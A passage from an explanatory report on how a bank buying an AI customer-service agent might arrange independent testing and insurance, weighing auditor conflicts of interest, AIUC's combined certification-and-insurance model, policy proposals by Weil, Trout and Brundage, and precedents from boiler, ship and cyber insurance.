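A bank could sensibly **pay for its own test**. In the earlier example, a test and repairs prevented $150,000 a year of harm that nobody would have compensated, so $80,000 would be a reasonable price if most of that harm fell on the bank. But the vendor could refuse to give the bank's tester access, and if all 40 buyers ordered their own tests, they would spend $3.2 million, largely on the same work. The bank isn't neutral either, because a manager who has promised to launch the agent by spring may also hope for a pass.

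**Sharing a test** avoids repeated work but tempts buyers not to contribute. If the vendor repairs the flaws that the tester finds, every buyer benefits, including those that paid nothing. If only ten buyers contribute, the price rises to $8,000 each. A shared test also covers only what the buyers have in common, so the bank would still need to check its own logins and settings.

**Assigning the tester** has the best evidence, although only as part of the Gujarat package. That reform needed a fee almost twice what plants had been paying and a regulator to make plants accept their auditors. For AI systems, a certification body could require any vendor that wants its certificate to accept an assigned tester. AIUC could assign its accredited auditors to vendors, but this wouldn't change who attacks the agent, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. An insurer could also choose the tester,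 though it has its own financial interests.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of frontier AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait for a set period first. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, much like the body that has overseen auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay, and call for urgent work on arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

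These proposals cover companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, so they don't apply to the small vendor that sells the bank its agent. Staff interviews and access to a model's internals would also be excessive for most support agents. But financial disclosure and standard terms would cost a small vendor little. Dattani and a colleague from AIUC are among the paper's many authors, and AIUC could gain business if more companies had to undergo audits.

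**Rechecking results** requires a funder who doesn't mind unfavorable findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund studies of audit quality and publish the findings. The bank could also pay a second tester to rerun part of the vendor's latest test, which should cost much less than a new test.

**Publishing failures** would make it harder for a vendor to hire three testers and show only the most favorable report. Testers could enter each test in a public register before they start, so that a missing result would be obvious. They could withhold details of a flaw until the vendor repaired it. The main risk is that some vendors would order easier tests, or none, to avoid a public failure. Buyers could counter this by treating an absent or narrow test as a warning.

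The bank could get several of these benefits through its contract without waiting for a new institution. The vendor would pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result, and the bank would choose the tester from a list of qualified firms. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to a similar upfront payment. The tester would send the full report to the bank and the vendor on the same day, and the vendor would disclose every other test from the past year. This would be cheaper than the Gujarat system but weaker, because the tester would still want the vendor's repeat business. Nobody knows how much of the 80% reduction in false passes such a contract would achieve.

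## Deciding whether the insurer should also run the tests

An insurer could choose the vendor's tester or run the tests itself. Unlike a tester paid a flat fee, the insurer loses money when a careless test misses a leak, so it has a reason to want accurate results, at least about the leaks it would have to pay for.

### The case for joining them

Kvist told Fortune that AI systems that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers get cheaper insurance for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) likewise argues that tying premiums to safety standards and certificates would give developers a financial reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a test and repairs could cut the vendor's premium from $300,000 a year to $75,000. A vendor that could count on that discount would save $225,000 a year in premiums by paying for an $80,000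 test.

Trout (2026), who works at AIUC, gives several reasons in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* why insurers try to reduce risks as well as price them. Lower risks let an insurer charge less and win customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. An insurer also has to tell careful applicants from careless ones, because otherwise it may attract too many careless ones and charge them too little.

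An insurer with many clients may also pay for safety work that no single client would. In Trout's example, a homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours from fire but gets nothing for it, while a company that insures the whole street gets most of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer of fifty AI vendors could learn of a new attack from one of them and test whether the other forty-nine are vulnerable to it.

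Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes building regulation around this incentive. Gabriel Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. His essay responds to proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Weil objects that the developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, as bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but spotting the leniency would take expertise that the government lacks, which is why the proposals rely on private verifiers in the first place.

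Weil would instead make frontier developers carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would judge how safe each developer was. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. The insurer could have an independent firm do the testing, but it would still choose the firm and pay if the firm was wrong.

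Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could afford. In a catastrophe larger than its capital, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The essay is about developers whose systems might harm strangers, for example through a cyberattack. Its argument applies fairly well to a bank's customers, who didn't choose the agent either. But disclosure would matter more to the bank than Weil's other proposals, because even an accurate assessment doesn't help the bank if the bank never sees it.

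### AIUC's stake and Korman's objection

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, as Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

A conflict of interest could arise at each step. AIUC could sell more certificates if it kept the standard's requirements easy to meet. When it tests an agent, it may be judging a vendor it helped to prepare. If it refuses a certificate, it may lose an insurance customer as well as a certification customer. The buyer also loses an independent second opinion. If AIUC's testers don't know about a kind of attack, the people who price its policies probably don't either. Accredited auditors such as Schellman are only a partial safeguard, because they leave the simulated attacks on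 the agent to AIUC.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would affect AIUC directly. How much depends on how AIUC is paid, because it is a managing general agent and doesn't pay the claims itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may receive another when losses are low, and names Beazley as an insurer behind the policies. It also points out that AIUC's incentive differs from that of an insurer that carries the whole risk. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in this market too.

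A hypothetical example shows how much more the insurer can lose than AIUC. Suppose the insurer is on course to make $3 million in a year from all the policies AIUC has sold, and AIUC gets a fifth of the profit, or $600,000. Then one vendor's agent leaks data, and the $8 million claim turns the profit into a $5 million loss. AIUC loses its $600,000, while the insurer ends up $7.4 million worse off.

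Suppose AIUC is considering a vendor with a 10% chance of such a leak within the year. Certifying it would cost AIUC an average of $60,000 in lost profit share. If AIUC earned a 15% commission on the vendor's $300,000 premium and made $30,000 from the testing, it would take in $75,000. AIUC would therefore gain an average of $15,000 by certifying a vendor on which the insurer could expect to lose more than twice the premium.

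The example leaves out AIUC's future business. AIUC needs an insurer to back the policies it sells, and an insurer that had just lost $5 million might end the arrangement. For a young company that hopes to grow, this threat probably matters more than one year's commission, and it is a good reason to take the founders' reply seriously. But serious leaks are rare, so lenient testing could go unnoticed for years. Buyers also don't normally see the contract between an agent like AIUC and its insurer, so they can't easily judge how strong the incentive is.

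### Where the insurer's interests differ from the buyer's

Even an insurer that carries the whole risk doesn't want quite the same test as the bank. In the earlier example, an $80,000 test and the repairs that followed cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%. This was worth $270,000 a year, counting the harm that nobody repays. The insurer saves only 1.5% of what it would have paid after a leak, an amount that depends on the contracts if we ignore legal costs.

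| What the insurer would pay after a leak | Its yearly saving from the test and repairs |
|---|---|
| $8 million, the vendor's whole debt to the bank | $120,000 |
| $5 million, because that is the policy's limit | $75,000 |
| $120,000, because the vendor's contract caps what it owes the bank | $1,800 |
| Nothing, because the loss is the value of a trade secret, which the policy excludes | $0 |

The insurer saves more than the test costs only if it would have to pay the full $8 million. The insurer could make the vendor pay for the test, but the vendor would add that cost to the premium when comparing offers and might choose an insurer that asked for less.

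A liability cap leaves the insurer little reason to test, at least for the bank's own claim. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably won't lead AI companies to take account of the harm they cause unless they are also liable for it. If the bank wants the vendor's insurer to care about leaks, it therefore has to negotiate a higher cap first.

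Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a higher cap doesn't help if the policy excludes their value. An insurer with ten days for testing would sensibly spend them on customer records, because it might have to pay claims over them. A software company worried about its source code could then receive a thorough report that hardly mentions it.

Some leaks cost the insurer nothing because nobody can prove them. A competitor who obtains a secret formula through an AI agent won't announce it, and the owner may never find out how it leaked. If only a quarter of leaks led to a claim, the insurer's saving in the first row would fall from $120,000 to $30,000, although the harm would be the same.

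An insurer may prefer that nobody writes a flaw down. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings can reduce what the insurer pays while making the next attack more likely to succeed. The bank needs to read a test report that lists unrepaired leaks, but such a report could also be evidence of negligence.

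An insurer that finds a flaw can also raise the premium instead of having the vendor fix it. The riskier vendor's $300,000 premium exceeds its expected loss by $140,000, while the $75,000 premium for a vendor that has made repairs exceeds its expected loss by only $35,000. The insurer has to cover its costs from these margins, but it may still earn more from the vendor with the leaky agent. Competition limits this, since another insurer could offer the vendor a lower price if it made repairs. Once the premium is fixed for the year, the insurer would also benefit from repairs, because it would keep the full $120,000 reduction in expected loss until renewal.

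Finally, an insurer can make money by being right on average. If it covers 100 vendors and two of them leak data each year, it can charge all of them the same price without knowing which two will leak. Trout observes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers can price it from crude facts such as a company's size and industry. The bank has only one vendor and wants to know whether that vendor will leak.

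### Whether being insured shows that an agent is safe

AIUC's founders believe that buyers can learn something about a product's quality from its insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. They consider it a credible signal, presumably because such a promise costs much more if the product is flawed. Some smaller vendors buy insurance to back similar promises, and insurers can require safeguards before selling it to them.

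But within months, companies from OpenAI to Adobe were offering similar copyright protection, according to Trout and colleagues. Customers benefited from the promise of compensation, though it became less useful for choosing between vendors, because a buyer can't tell which product is safer from a promise they all make.

Proof of insurance has a similar weakness, because it shows that an insurer accepted the vendor but usually omits the price. In the bank example, an $8 million policy costs 3.75% of its limit before the repairs and about 0.9% after them, but the proof of cover could be identical in both cases. The bank would learn much more from the premium, although the premium also depends on the deductible and the exclusions, and vendors may not want to reveal it.

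Insurance is most useful as evidence of an agent's safety when the policy explicitly covers data leaks, the insurer has read a test of that particular agent, and the insurer would lose a lot of money if the test were wrong. "Silent" cover, where the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, is no evidence of safety because nobody assessed the AI. A lack of insurance is weak evidence of danger, because a vendor with $2 billion may not need it.

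### What earlier insurers did

People who favour combining testing with insurance often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on many electrical goods. According to Weil, fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for burnt buildings and needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because buyers of electrical goods are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. That is only partly true of the bank's agent, since a leak would mainly expose customers who had no part in buying the agent.

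Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an imperfect precedent for a firm that both tests and insures. It tested products but didn't sell insurance, and the insurers behind it covered buildings, so they didn't lose a manufacturer's premium when its lamp failed a test. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be a laboratory that banks' cyber insurers jointly fund to test vendors' agents.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has a similar structure. American car insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it, and it publishes crash ratings without insuring anyone. Trout and colleagues write that its work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It probably did, but the rate had already fallen by roughly three quarters between the early 1920s and 1959, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

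AIUC is also among the funders of AVERI, a separate institute for independent AI audits that Brundage leads and that had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Funding a separate auditor is closer to UL's arrangement than AIUC's own combination of testing and insurance is.

The best precedent for one firm both inspecting and insuring is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Businessmen in Connecticut founded it in 1866, when exploding boilers were killing workers and steamboat passengers. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and returned while the policy ran. The company often spent more on inspections than on claims. Boiler explosions became much rarer in the following century, although engineers' safety codes and state laws also contributed.

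Boilers suited this arrangement unusually well because an explosion is impossible to hide, much of the damage falls on property that the policy covers, and boilers change slowly enough for an inspection to stay useful for months. An AI agent can change in an afternoon, and a leak may never be discovered. The same company, now called HSB, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurance covers injuries, harm from advertising and property damage, such as a flood caused by a chatbot's bad installation advice. Those losses are easier to detect than the copying of a customer list.

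Ship inspection was once closely tied to insurance but later separated from it. In 1760, people who did business at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to grade ships, so that insurers and merchants could tell which were seaworthy. Shipowners disliked its grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 into what is now Lloyd's Register, with shipowners, merchants and insurers sharing control. Today, shipowners choose and pay the inspection body, called a classification society, and insurers commonly cover a ship only if it keeps its classification.

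Classification societies gave insurers a shared source of information about ships, but shipowners could look for a lenient one. The tanker Erika held a valid classification from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later convicted RINA over the oil spill. By 1999, some of the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities had begun sending their own inspectors aboard. They still used the societies' reports but no longer relied on them alone. An insurer of AI agents could do the same by rerunning part of a vendor's test.

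### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because it covers data leaks and the technology changes quickly, but it is also the least encouraging one. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to make their clients more secure. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

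For many years, insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. Travelers, for example, accepted a signed statement from ICS about login security and challenged it only after an attack. An insurer that works this way can avoid paying some claims when the answers were false, but it does little to prevent attacks.

Trout is more hopeful about recent practice. Some cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, and insurers have come to require certain common safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. Trout thinks breach disclosure laws have also helped, because companies that can't hide an incident have more reason to prevent the next one.

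Trout also notes that cyber insurers have kept their losses under control relative to premiums. This is good evidence that they charge enough, but weak evidence that their clients are secure, since an insurer can get the same result by raising prices or lowering coverage limits. To measure insurance's effect on security, a researcher would have to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which is difficult because companies that buy insurance may be more careful, or more worried, to begin with.

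CSIS concludes that cyber insurers never gained the means to check their clients' security, and that AI insurers should have them from the start. AIUC can fairly claim to have acted on this, since it requires certification and quarterly tests before it will insure an agent. Trout adds that finding out how an AI system fails by attacking it is much cheaper than finding out how a nuclear plant fails. An AI insurer therefore needn't rely on questionnaires the way early cyber insurers did, but it could still repeat their other mistake of relaxing requirements to keep customers.

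### Trout's conditions

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurers reduced harm in some industries and not in others. Trout lists AIUC as an affiliation but states that other organisations funded the research.

Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the losses. Suppose the bank's vendor has a 2% yearly chance of a leak without insurance and lets it rise to 3% after buying a policy. If the insurer's tests and requirements then cut the chance to 1%, insurance has reduced harm overall, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they cut it only to 2.5%, customers would have been safer if the vendor had stayed uninsured.

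Trout's method has two steps. The first is to ask whether companies were taking too little care before they had insurance, perhaps because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, were under pressure to beat a rival to market, or were overconfident. If so, the second is to ask whether the insurer will correct this, which depends on the kind of client, risk, and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

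The bank's vendor partly meets the first condition, since it couldn't pay for a large leak. But Trout finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety when the risk is small or the product mainly harms its own buyers, because buyers can already punish a careless seller by going elsewhere. The bank can switch vendors, at least if it learns of the leak, but its customers can't punish the vendor as easily. Protecting them is therefore the main argument for involving an insurer.

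The second condition looks more doubtful. The agent changes often, so an insurer would struggle to keep its assessment current. The premium after repairs is also only $75,000, less than the $80,000 that the test costs. The insurer can't pay for the test out of the premium, so it has to make the vendor pay, accept a cheaper test, or spread the cost over many clients.

Insurers do more in nuclear power, where the stakes are higher. According to Trout, they estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety. They can justify examining each site closely because they cover few sites and a single accident could be extremely expensive.

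Trout therefore sees the most promise in insuring catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and recommends a specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. Policymakers would probably have to require the insurance. If Trout is right, insurers have less to contribute in the market where AIUC now sells policies for customer-service and voice agents than in the market for catastrophic risks, which hardly exists yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report led by AIUC, is more optimistic about the agent market. It proposes that the industry jointly build what insurers need to cover agents, including incident data, standards and monitoring, and argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030.

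### Three arrangements for the bank

The bank's vendor could buy testing and insurance from one firm, buy a policy from an insurer that relies on an independent tester's report, or keep the two entirely separate.

| | One firm does both | The insurer relies on an independent report | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if the test misses a leak | The firm, to the extent that it shares in the claims | The insurer, which may stop accepting that tester's work | The insurer, which never saw the test |
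| What the bank gets | A certificate and a policy for the same agent | A report from one firm and a policy from another that has read it | A report, and a policy that the insurer priced without it |
| Main weakness | One misjudgement can affect both | The insurer may accept the report without checking it | The vendor gets no discount for repairs |
| Yearly cost in the example | Depends on the package | $80,000 for the test and $75,000 for the policy | $80,000 for the test and $300,000 for the policy |

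Using one firm for both testing and insurance is convenient for a buyer without specialist staff. The vendor completes one application, and the policy is more likely to cover the agent that the firm tested. If the firm pays claims from its own capital, it also has a strong reason to look for leaks that would lead to claims. The bank should ask how much of each claim the firm would bear, and get someone else to test for losses that the policy excludes.

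The best choice for the bank seems to be an insurer that relies on an independent tester's report. The tester earns nothing from selling the policy, and the insurer has a reason to question a weak report. CSIS and Weil both accept a version of this arrangement but disagree about who should hire the tester. CSIS would let AI developers hire licensed verifiers, and argues that an insurer relying on their work still has its own money at risk. Weil wants the tester to answer to the insurer. A tester hired by the vendor may be too lenient, while one hired by the insurer may neglect losses that the insurer doesn't cover. The bank can reduce both problems by helping to choose the tester and agreeing on what the test must include.

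Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* offers another reason to divide the work. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, compares proposed audit laws partly by how well they separate the company that builds an AI system, the company that tests it and the body that sets the standard. If the bank's tester also wrote the standard, the test would probably have the same gaps as the standard.

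Keeping testing separate from insurance costs the vendor $225,000 a year more in the example, because an insurer that never sees the test has no reason to lower the premium. Separation still makes sense when insurance can't cover the main loss, for example when that loss is a company's source code or when no insurer will accept a clinic's AI supplier.

If the bank chooses the middle arrangement, the insurer should receive the tester's full report at the same time as the bank. The test should include ways that losses excluded by the policy could occur. The insurer should confirm in writing which report it relied on and which version of the agent that report describes. Written confirmation would make it harder for the insurer to argue after a leak that the vendor had misled it. The vendor should also have to tell the insurer before replacing the model or giving the agent a new tool, so that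 the insurer can confirm the policy still applies.
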